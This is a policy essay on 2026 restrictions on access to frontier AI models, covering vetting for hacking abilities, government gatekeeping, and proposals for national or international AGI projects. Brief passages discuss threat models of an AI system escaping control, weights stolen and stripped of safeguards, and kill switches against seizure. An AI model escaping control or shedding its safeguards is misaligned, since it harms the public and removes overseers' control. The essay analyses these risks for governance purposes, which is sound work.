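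Developers of open models still had reason to complain. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left them out when it previewed the framework, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted it published. A large developer that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a small one has to guess whether its next model will still qualify for the exemption. Outsiders had also lost a way to check the government's judgements, because officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

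Companies could apparently become "trusted partners" and get access to new models before the public. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, demand was high, but nobody outside the administration seemed to know how the scheme worked. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House also wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute did, although the institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

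Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Google gave access first to some cyber defenders and then to trusted partners in its Fairwind Program, while taking part in the government's voluntary testing. Meanwhile, developers could use the older Gemini 4 Argon at the same introductory price. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use Carbon.

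| What people were waiting for | Restriction began | Who had access meanwhile | General access | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities at Mythos's level | 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 63 days |
| Fable 5 after the shutdown | 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 customers | About 9 July | About 13 days |
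| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Some cyber defenders, then partners | 10 November | 13 days |
| Mythos's full hacking abilities | 7 April | Vetted organisations | None by December | Eight months so far |

The waits for general use got shorter, though the table probably understates the delay for the later releases. If officials examine a model for weeks before its developer announces it, the table doesn't count those weeks, because they come before its first date. Two weeks is also a larger part of a model's useful life than it used to be. Google, for example, released its next model, Gemini 4 Neon, in the same month that it opened Carbon to everyone.

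### What holds in December

Anyone can now buy access to the leading models' general abilities, but users must still be vetted to use their hacking and biology skills. Anthropic was following this pattern by September, when it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Today the public gets Fable 5.2, and vetted cyber defenders and life scientists get Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards.

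Most users lose little from this. In the results that Anthropic published with *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research by AI agents and Mythos scored 75.3%. The difference is likely to be much greater for somebody designing proteins or testing a bank's defences, since those are the areas where Fable's safeguards intervene. (Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores there.)

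Access for vetted users has also improved on the other measures. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price in April. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which also cover several of Anthropic's other models. Anthropic describes the scheme as its own verification programme, and it's unclear whether officials still have a say over individual members. The White House had still not published its framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it appears not to have done so since.

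### Where customers could turn

When Fable 5 disappeared, its users had decent alternatives. The directive left both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on sale. Opus, an older Anthropic model, was the nearest substitute, only four points behind Fable on the Artificial Analysis index, and GPT-5.5 was five points behind. Customers on OpenRouter had tended to move between models from the same developer, so most of Fable's users probably switched to Opus. This is a guess, because Anthropic gave no figures for lost customers in either of its statements. Traffic data for the weeks around 12 June would show how many went to OpenAI or Google instead.

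Competition between developers did little to soften the effect of the restriction, because a single project that kept its previous model on sale would have given users the same fallback. Competition would have mattered far more if the directive had covered every Claude model. Users could then have switched to GPT-5.5, whereas customers of a single project would have had only the much weaker open-weight models.

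Cyber defenders who lost Mythos 5 were in a harder position. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a plausible replacement, but OpenAI would have had to admit them. From 26 June, the government was also involved in the list of customers who could use OpenAI's newest general model. For the last few days of June, customers who weren't on a list couldn't use the newest model from either company.

### Did competition shorten the restrictions?

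Competition gave Anthropic strong reasons to get Fable 5 back quickly. It was racing OpenAI to go public, and Bove notes that investors would have worried that the government could switch off its models at will. Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Competitors' models also helped Anthropic argue its case, because it could show that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 produced the same exploit. It could not have done this if nobody else had built a comparable model.

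But the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had trained the new classifier and, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, agreed to security commitments. A single private project could have offered those too. Competition may have brought Fable back sooner by making Anthropic concede more, since a company losing customers every day is in a weak position to bargain.

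Competition may have hastened the release of Carbon, which Google opened to the public the day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Google had promised access "as soon as possible" without naming a date, and keeping its best model restricted would have been awkward while a stronger one was on sale. But the timing could easily be a coincidence, since companies plan launches of this size well in advance.

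The restrictions on hacking abilities are a better test, because they lasted long enough that competition could have weakened them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models at Mythos's level within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Six months later, the leading developers still vet the people who want those abilities. They have widened their lists of approved users and cut prices, but none has tried to win customers by dropping vetting. Any developer that did so would risk being blamed for the first serious attack, and probably a directive like Anthropic's.

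### Choice and pressure

The early restrictions were largely the developers' own choice. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried about disinformation, and it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group almost a month before the executive order. But it did not act in isolation from Washington. On 30 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Neowin (2026) that OpenAI would work with "the entire ecosystem and the government" on trusted access. By then Anthropic's programme had been running for three weeks, and officials were taking a close interest in who joined it.

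GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of government pressure, because OpenAI said it was acting on a request. Complying was formally voluntary, but the request came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused. Google's case is harder to classify because it chose to give Carbon to cyber defenders first, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, but was also taking part in government testing. Nothing in Google's announcement suggests that officials picked the users.

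One developer's caution can also become a rule for others. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the new scrutiny. He said Amodei came to Washington in April and in effect told officials he had built a cyber weapon. That is an unfriendly description of a safety warning, but the sequence is plausible: Anthropic announced that its model was too dangerous for general sale, officials concluded that similar models might be too, and just over eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI launched a model to 20 customers, even though by OpenAI's own assessment it didn't cross the line.

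### How one gatekeeper can join up several developers

Merging developers' separate access lists into one can shut out far more people, even if the refusal rate stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each refuse one applicant in five, and their decisions are unrelated. The chance that all three refuse the same applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one office decides for all three and also refuses one in five, 20% of applicants get nothing, which is 25 times as many.

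That overstates the difference, because developers would have doubts about many of the same applicants. Suppose every developer refuses the same 10% of applicants, and each refuses another 10% for its own reasons. Each still turns away 20%, but only about 10% are refused everywhere. A single gatekeeper that refused 20% would therefore shut out about twice as many people. The harm would fall on applicants about whom reasonable reviewers disagree, such as a small foreign security firm or an independent researcher.

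Delays work similarly. With independent reviews, a customer who just wants a model of a given strength waits only for the quickest developer. But if every new model goes through the same 30-day review, a quicker developer no longer shortens the customer's wait.

Officials who control access also have different incentives from developers, who earn money by admitting customers their rivals refused. An official gains nothing from the sale and will get much more blame for an attack than for a useful project that never started. The economic argument included the same worry about a single project's managers. It applies here even though the companies being reviewed are still rivals, because they all need the same permission to sell.

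Several developers under a gatekeeper still differ from a single project. Their approved models compete on price and quality, which a single project's wouldn't. The companies can object in public, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and can test one another's claims on their own models. The gatekeeper also has little control over Chinese developers, and it reportedly chose not to restrict cheaper open models. So a gatekeeper can make several developers act like a single project in deciding who gets the newest models and when, while older capabilities keep spreading much as before.

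### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI's commentary, written while Fable 5 was still offline, raises three kinds of objection to the restrictions. One is fragmentation, meaning that each developer and each government sets its own levels of access, often without published criteria or any way to appeal. The commentary also contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which lets officials demand access to models too but sets out their powers in public law. Independent testers also suffer, because nobody has agreed how much access is enough to check a model's safety.

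A common government list would reduce this fragmentation, but applicants would lose the alternatives they have under separate lists, where an applicant whom Anthropic rejects for unclear reasons can still try OpenAI. RUSI's complaint about secrecy is stronger, and the events of August and September supported it. The threshold, the framework and the route to trusted-partner status all stayed hidden from the people they affected.

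According to RUSI, the restrictions exclude every country except the United States. The June shutdown showed US allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight, and RUSI expects them to respond by building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese. British companies including BAE Systems had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme was already building on Alibaba's Qwen.

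The evidence that the restrictions excluded foreign users in particular is mixed. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only organisations in the United States got access, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. But Fable 5 came back to users everywhere on the same day, and the access list for GPT-5.6 excluded nearly all Americans too. Foreign organisations that need the restricted abilities are most at risk, because they depend on a government that has no obligation to them.

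RUSI considers capture the most serious concern. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone with a government that can reward it with contracts or punish it with directives, and the government ends up shaping what the company offers. Anthropic is the obvious example. The Pentagon had already labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. To end the June dispute, Anthropic promised officials early access to its most advanced models, teams to work on shared government priorities, and a significant amount of computing power, which ordinary customers can't use.

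Statements from the administration and the companies bear on RUSI's charges, though they weren't direct replies. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary and that it was collaborating with the developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which does little to ease fears of capture. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without any law behind them.

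Although Anthropic was angry at the government in June, it agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. It also wanted the same rules for every frontier developer. Equal rules would protect Anthropic from being singled out again, but they wouldn't by themselves help a customer whom the government had refused, since the refusal would then apply at every company.

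## When does restricting access protect people better?

A refusal costs the applicant something, but it may protect somebody else. Most people who would suffer from an attack on a hospital's computers will never apply to use a hacking model, and they are safer if criminals can't use one either. For some capabilities, that protection could be worth more than the access everybody gives up. The argument that a single project would provide it more reliably goes like this:

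1. Some AI capabilities help attackers more than defenders, at least at first.
2. Defenders who get such a capability first can repair weaknesses before attackers find them.
3. If several developers have the capability, attackers can go to the least careful one.
4. Each extra project also gives thieves another target.

The claims about attackers and defenders could justify restrictions under any arrangement. Only the claims about careless developers and theft favour having one project.

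### Do attackers gain more?

A tool that finds software flaws can help people repair them or break in. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts that both sides will use such tools heavily, and cites Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed all of them. But an attacker may need only one usable flaw, while a defender has to fix every serious one and then get users to install the update.

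Past experience with widely available security tools is fairly encouraging. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that automated testing tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers could bring down leading sites in the early years of the web.

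A lot depends on whether the owner of a vulnerable system can repair it. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to patch. Industrial equipment and household appliances are often hard or impossible to patch, so they would keep those behind firewalls. They expect that defenders will "probably" win in the end, after perhaps a few years of constant hacks.

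Attackers might have a bigger advantage outside software. A LessWrong commenter on the Forethought note argued from intuition that if one group tried to destroy humanity and an equally equipped group tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. The commenter gave engineered pandemics as one example of technology that seems to favour attack. Hadshar replied elsewhere in the discussion that nobody yet knows which side future technologies will favour, and that society should prepare for both possibilities.

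### What a head start is worth

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing as a way to give the most important defenders an advantage before similar models spread. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* explains why that advantage could last. Mythos found only one very old flaw in OpenBSD, which suggests that flaws are finite and get harder to find as defenders remove them. If attackers' tools later find mostly the same flaws, attackers won't be able to use the ones defenders have already repaired.

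A head start for defenders lasts only until attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. Six months is a reasonable assumption for hacking, given the gap that Epoch AI measured in October. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders can repair 150 a month. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers can exploit any unrepaired flaw from the first day. One way to measure the danger is to add up the months that each flaw is unrepaired and attackers can find it. The number of unrepaired flaws falls steadily from 1,000 to zero over 6.7 months, so the total is 1,000 × 6.7 / 2, or about 3,300 flaw-months.

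Now suppose the developer gives the model only to chosen defenders for six months, and they repair 100 flaws a month. When everyone else gets the capability, 400 flaws are left. Defenders then repair 150 a month, and the total danger is about 530 flaw-months. If the chosen defenders repair only 20 a month, 880 flaws are left and the total is about 2,600. If they repair none, the restriction only delays the full 3,300 flaw-months.

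| Who gets the model first | Danger if attackers catch up after six months | Danger if attackers catch up after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen defenders, who repair 100 flaws a month | 530 | 2,900 |
| Chosen defenders, who repair 20 flaws a month | 2,600 | 6,300 |
| Everyone at once, with 150 repairs a month | 3,300 | 3,300 |

In the last column, attackers get an equivalent model after two months, through theft or from a careless rival, while most defenders still wait the full six. If the chosen defenders are also slow, the restriction nearly doubles the danger. (The example treats all flaws as equally serious and ignores new ones, so only the comparisons matter.)

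Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, have been slow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, projects made just under 100 known repairs a month. At that pace, six months of restricted access would give them time to repair less than 2% of the almost 38,000 candidate flaws that Claude models had produced.

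That percentage makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because reviewers check the most serious candidates first and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Repairs also seem to have sped up in the autumn. The security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes five months into Glasswing, though it may have counted differently from Anthropic.

Keeping the model from attackers gave open-source projects more time, but they had too few people to make full use of that time. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The programming language PHP, which runs nearly 70% of websites, depends on a small number of volunteers, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026). A flaw in PHP took many sites down in October. Giving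 these volunteers the model wouldn't have been enough, because they also needed time and money.

Publishing a fix can also alert attackers to the flaw. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes how he posted a proposed fix for some open-source web software and within minutes saw his server log attempts to exploit the flaw. His own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough description. Defenders therefore have to get the update onto users' machines very quickly, and a long head start in finding flaws doesn't help with that.

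### Defenders who aren't on the list

Restricting access keeps tools from defenders as well as attackers, and the defenders left out are often the least protected. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, called early access for the largest software vendors sensible. Models like Mythos work best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, so those vendors could fix many vulnerabilities before attackers caught up.

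But Schneier argued in the same essay that fifty companies can't replace the whole research community's knowledge. Mythos was probably weakest on unusual software, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems. An attacker who understood one of those fields could supply the expertise the model lacked, while specialists who might have defended those systems had no access to it. Schneier thought Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but a private company was still deciding whose infrastructure to defend first, and people who had no say would be harmed by its mistakes. He wanted independent audits, published error rates and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, which wouldn't require a general release.

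That is a good argument for a broader list but a weaker one for releasing the model to everyone, because a hospital without security staff would gain little from a release that criminals could use immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan want help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and they stress that this takes funding and planning as well as tools.

Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, goes further and argues that restrictions deny defenders the first technology that might put them ahead of attackers. He saw no surge in successful attacks from AI, and inferred that a shortage of new flaws had not been holding attackers back. If he is right, keeping flaw-finding tools from attackers protects people less than it seems to. But he wrote in June, before open-weight models reached Mythos's level.

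Companies that own their code can patch it much faster than volunteers can patch open-source software. In May Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times the number of open-source repairs on Anthropic's dashboard in November. The flaws may have been less serious on average, but many companies with access to a slightly weaker model can evidently fix a lot of them.

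Developers can also share a restricted model's findings without giving out access to it. Anthropic now offers open-source maintainers a free scanner that uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends them reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). A single project could do the same for every hospital and power company in the country, which would answer much of Schneier's complaint. These organizations would still depend on the project to scan the right systems, and they couldn't use the model for anything else.

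Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions could concentrate control of AI in a few companies and US agencies. It also raises RUSI's concern that officials can use such controls to punish companies, and argues that focusing on keeping attackers out diverts money from stronger defences. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind, but opposes making restriction the normal policy.

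The warning about concentrated control is more convincing than the warning about money. The Stimson Center cites a proposed $700 million budget cut at the main US civilian cyber-defence agency as evidence of neglect, but the government could have restricted Mythos without that cut. Anthropic's programme both restricted access and paid for repairs.

### The least careful developer

Suppose two developers vet everyone who wants to use a dangerous capability and a third sells it to anyone who pays. Attackers will go to the third, so the other two's vetting will achieve very little. Another commenter on the Forethought note argued similarly that several projects are only as secure as the least secure one.

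If each developer's caution is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, one developer chosen at random scores 50 on average. The least careful of three scores 25 on average, so people are more exposed with three developers even though the typical developer is no worse. But the most careful of the three scores 75 on average. In his reply, Davidson argued that this "one good apple" might save the bunch. A single responsible developer could find and share better safety methods, or show competitors that being careful is commercially possible.

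The risk of misuse depends more on the developer with the weakest safeguards, because attackers can use its model even if another developer's safeguards are good. The best reply to this argument for fewer projects is that a government can set a minimum standard for every developer without merging them. The commenter who raised the danger of more projects thought regulation that strict would amount to centralisation, but Davidson disagreed because several organisations would still train their own models. The events of 2026 showed that one office can make several developers restrict access together, though customers then lose much of the choice that competition gave them.

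A single Western project also can't remove the least careful developer if that developer is Chinese. It could hold back a new capability until Chinese open-weight models caught up, so if the present gap holds, it would protect people better than several unregulated developers for about six months. This advantage could last longer if the project stopped others from training on its outputs. It would be smaller if Western developers were already vetting users, as they now do for hacking.

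The commenter also argued that AI could be dangerous without anyone misusing it. Each project that builds AGI adds a separate risk that a system escapes control, and the commenter thought one bad system would do more harm than a good one could prevent. If three projects each independently had a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 14% (1 − 0.95³). Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* had described a more extreme case, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version.

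Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe, and that she worried more about one misaligned system with no rivals than about one among several well-behaved systems. Another problem with the calculation is that it counts projects instead of dangerous models. A single project that trained ten new models would take the risk ten times, while three regulated developers might take it only once each. A single project reduces this risk by pausing to check each model before training the next, but merging developers doesn't guarantee those checks.

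### One target or several

Thieves who copy a model's weights can use the model without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, all else equal, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, a larger budget than any one of several developers, and probably the best protection the US government can provide.

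But a national project would show how much the United States valued AGI, which could provoke heavier attacks, and earlier ones that leave less time to build defences. Its size could also make it harder to guard. In Hadshar's example, a national project with 1,000 employees replaces three companies with 100 each. A spy would have one organisation to enter instead of three, but more than three times as many people to try to recruit.

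A commenter used invented numbers to illustrate the disadvantage of having several projects. If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project, and splitting the effort among three projects reduces the chance at each to 33%, the chance of stealing from at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance at each would have to fall to about 21%. But if the single project attracts more determined thieves, who raise its risk from 50% to 70%, the two arrangements are equally safe.

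The calculation assumes that success against one project is unrelated to success against another. If all three used the same government-designed security, a method that failed against the first would probably fail against the others, and the total risk would be closer to 33% than 70%. But a method that worked against one might then work against all three.

Hadshar expected that the government could secure two to five projects at the fourth level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps at the fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable states. She thought it mattered most whether each project was secure enough, since two projects above that threshold might be fine even if one would be safer still. She and Davidson say in the note that they aren't security experts, so it would be good to ask people who are.

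Another commenter thought the note should compare the arrangements at the same level of capability instead of on the same date. A single project with everyone's computing power might build a dangerous model a year sooner, and would then need excellent security a year sooner.

Forethought concludes that centralising AI development might not reduce the chance that China steals model weights, because China is highly capable and especially motivated. Centralising is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves, such as criminal groups. That would be a real benefit, but it doesn't justify turning customers away, because a developer can guard its weights closely while selling access through an API. The risk of theft is therefore a stronger reason to limit the number of copies of a model than to limit the number of users.

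### Delay or permanent exclusion

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could help people commit catastrophic attacks but rejects permanent restriction as the solution. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to track advanced chips, secure model weights and require safeguards against misuse. Toner thinks each measure may be useful, but that none can keep a particular capability scarce for long, because the cost of matching an older model falls quickly.

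She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned land, and would still fail. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that relying on restriction is brittle, because if society neglects its defences, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could do enormous damage.

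Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She would use it to strengthen defences, and supports modest delays to lengthen it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also treats adaptation as a complement to restricting capabilities, not a replacement. According to Aspen Digital, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged executives in June 2026 to act within months.

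A short delay makes most sense when defenders can repair much of the damage an attacker might do, the people able to make those repairs have access, and attackers can't get equivalent AI in the meantime. Browsers meet these conditions well, but old industrial equipment does not. Preparing for biological attacks could take years of work on vaccines, disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment, so a six-month delay would help but wouldn't be enough. Toner herself doubts that society would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years.

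Permanently restricting access to a capability is easier to justify when nobody can build an adequate defence against it, a single failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, and few people have a legitimate use for it. The restriction also has to be enforceable, which may be easier for physical materials than for software. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill. A government could restrict dangerous materials indefinitely while letting most people use general AI. Hadshar thought some technologies shouldn't spread widely, and asked whether regulation and security could contain them without reducing the number of developers or access to safer tools.

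A single project couldn't control any one capability forever, but it could always keep the public from using the newest model if it finished each new model before outsiders matched the previous one. The reason for restricting one model therefore shouldn't automatically justify restricting the next.

The spread of Mythos-level models is an ambiguous test of whether delaying wider access was worthwhile. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been "more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had reached that level and been available for over a month with little visible harm. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, Lambert became more nervous but largely kept his view that open models speed up existing risks instead of creating a new kind of disaster. However, defenders had months to make repairs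 before GLM-5.3 arrived, so the early lack of visible harm might mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the extra time helped defenders prevent harm.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model, did about as well in December as June's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Users can remove Kimi's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Refusing Mythos 5 to a small security firm therefore no longer keeps hacking abilities of that strength from attackers. Defenders still have a head start only in what newer models such as Mythos 5.2 can do beyond that level.

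## Which rules could secure broad access under either arrangement?

Vetting customers may be right for hacking and biology, but most uses of frontier models are much less dangerous, and for those the problem is ensuring that somebody keeps selling access. A single project would need rules requiring it to sell access at all. Several developers may need rules too, in case one pulls far ahead or all of them refuse the same customers. The proposals differ in who trains the models, who sells access, who sets the terms and what happens when somebody breaks a promise.

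### One trainer and many sellers

Forethought suggests limiting a single project's power by splitting the work between it and private companies. Only the project would do pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. It would also test the model for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the model, build products on it and compete to sell API access. The companies couldn't race one another to train bigger models, and the project would have no products of its own to favour.

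The project would still need some post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant or agent) for its tests and its own research. A fuller version of the idea would let the project build agents that do AI research. It would then have the country's best research agents from the first day, while everybody else waited for the handover. The access lag would depend on a handover deadline, which the proposal doesn't set. Forethought asks only that the shared models be near the state of the art.

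Competition among the sellers wouldn't make the model cheap by itself. In the earlier worked example, three rival developers sold 60 units at a price of 40. Suppose instead that one project pays the 300 for training and charges six resellers a fee on each unit, on top of the running cost of 20. If the project wants as much profit as possible, it charges a fee of 40. The resellers then sell about 34 units at a price of 66. That is worse for users than buying directly from a monopolist at 60, because the project and the resellers each add a margin. If a regulator limits the fee to what recovers the cost of training, the fee falls below 5 and users do better than they did with three rivals. (This ignores what the resellers spend on adapting the model.)

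| Arrangement | Fee per unit | Units sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six resellers, project chooses its fee | 40 | 34 | 66 |
| Three rival developers | None | 60 | 40 |
| Six resellers, fee only covers training | 4.6 | 65 | 35 |
| Project sells directly and breaks even | None | 76 | 24 |

A rule about what developers may charge for access matters more than the number of sellers. But a project that can only recover its costs has no financial reason to improve its next model, so it would need another motive, such as government orders or competition with China.

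If the project stopped supplying new models, the resellers couldn't train their own, because the design forbids it. Resellers that held the weights could go on selling the last model they received, but those that adapted it on the project's computers would have nothing to sell. Handing over the weights therefore protects users much better, though it also gives thieves six more places to steal them from.

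### A partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The partners would buy chips together, and the companies would help to train the AI models. He models it partly on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a private contractor leads the work and each partner country's place in the queue depends partly on what it paid. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

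Belfield describes two ways the partnership could sell access. It could run one central API for users in all the member countries. Or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access there. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. Licensing might not create more competition than the central API, because a country's citizens would still face a monopoly if it licensed only one seller and foreign licensees couldn't sell there.

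The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, object later, and leave if unhappy. Leaving is a serious threat because the United States depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan for advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would be less serious once the United States had all the chips it needed to build AGI, which is also when allies would most want to use that threat.

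If the first models went well, the partnership would gradually absorb the private developers by controlling the supply of chips. Manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a time. Companies would get them once the partnership had finished its training run and moved on to the next generation, which Belfield expects to happen every one to two years. Independent developers would therefore always be behind, though customers of the licensed sellers might not be.

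Belfield proposes no rule about prices. He expects companies to invest because they could profit from the project, but he concedes that going from about four frontier projects to one would leave less room for experiment. He suggests that poorer countries outside the partnership might have something to bargain with, but doesn't say how they would get access.

### MacAskill's international project

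The multi-country project that MacAskill outlines for Forethought would hire one or more existing companies to train its models. Members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere without the project's approval. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15%. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that had kept to the rules.

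Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could take most decisions alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). This protects allies from a reckless American decision, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to get access, because any four founders, or the United States alone, could block a release. A treaty meant to spread access could instead put each tested model on sale by a fixed date unless two thirds voted to delay it.

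MacAskill's draft treaty is weaker than his proposal in two places. The proposal offers "cheap restricted API access" to non-members that don't train frontier models. The treaty gives them only a right to buy access to whichever models the project has chosen to open, with no provision on price. The treaty also leaves out the separate consent of the founders, which could let the United States decide every major question alone. Companies could own shares but not vote them, so if they bought the whole 23% and only the other 77 points counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to do so. These differences are probably slips in a note that MacAskill calls work in progress, but users' access would depend on the treaty's wording.

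He gives more thought than Belfield to what happens if the United States seizes the project. Under his proposal, half the data centres would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and it would take six of them to decrypt the model. An established method, Shamir's secret sharing, can split a key so that any six pieces reveal it and five reveal nothing. In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another copy of his note, he concedes that the Americans might refuse the kill switches. Each founder might then own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

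These protections are better suited to stopping a coup than to enforcing a promise to sell access. Someone has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the computers it runs on may be able to copy it. Switching off the data centres would end everybody's access, which is far too drastic a response to a high price or a late release.

The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and would use its lead to slow down at dangerous moments. Users could wait longer for a better model. They might also pay a lot for it, since members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and the proposal sets no price for ordinary customers. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

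### Intelsat

MacAskill modelled his project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government feared a private monopoly. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T planned its own network. Most telephone traffic was between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries, and its satellites would have needed expensive ground stations. The government wanted influence in those countries during the Cold War, so it backed satellites that stay above one spot on the earth and work with simpler stations. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

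Here a publicly directed monopoly probably reached poor users sooner than a private company would have. But access was one reason for building the system, which isn't true of most plans for a national AGI project.

Under the first agreements, in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and new members could never reduce its share below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other countries. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%.

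*Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) describes how Intelsat's ownership worked after that. Each country named a telecommunications company or agency to invest in Intelsat. That investor's share of the ownership and board votes matched its country's share of the traffic. In 1999, for instance, the United States accounted for 22% of traffic, so its company held about 22% of the ownership and votes. Governments also met in an assembly where each had one vote.

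Tying ownership to use is a clever protection against overcharging. An owner that pays a fifth of the charges and gets back a fifth of the profits gains nothing from higher prices. MacAskill's fixed shares don't have this property, because a country could own half the project and account for a tenth of its use. (Intelsat's owners were mostly state telephone companies, so the protection didn't necessarily reach people making calls.)

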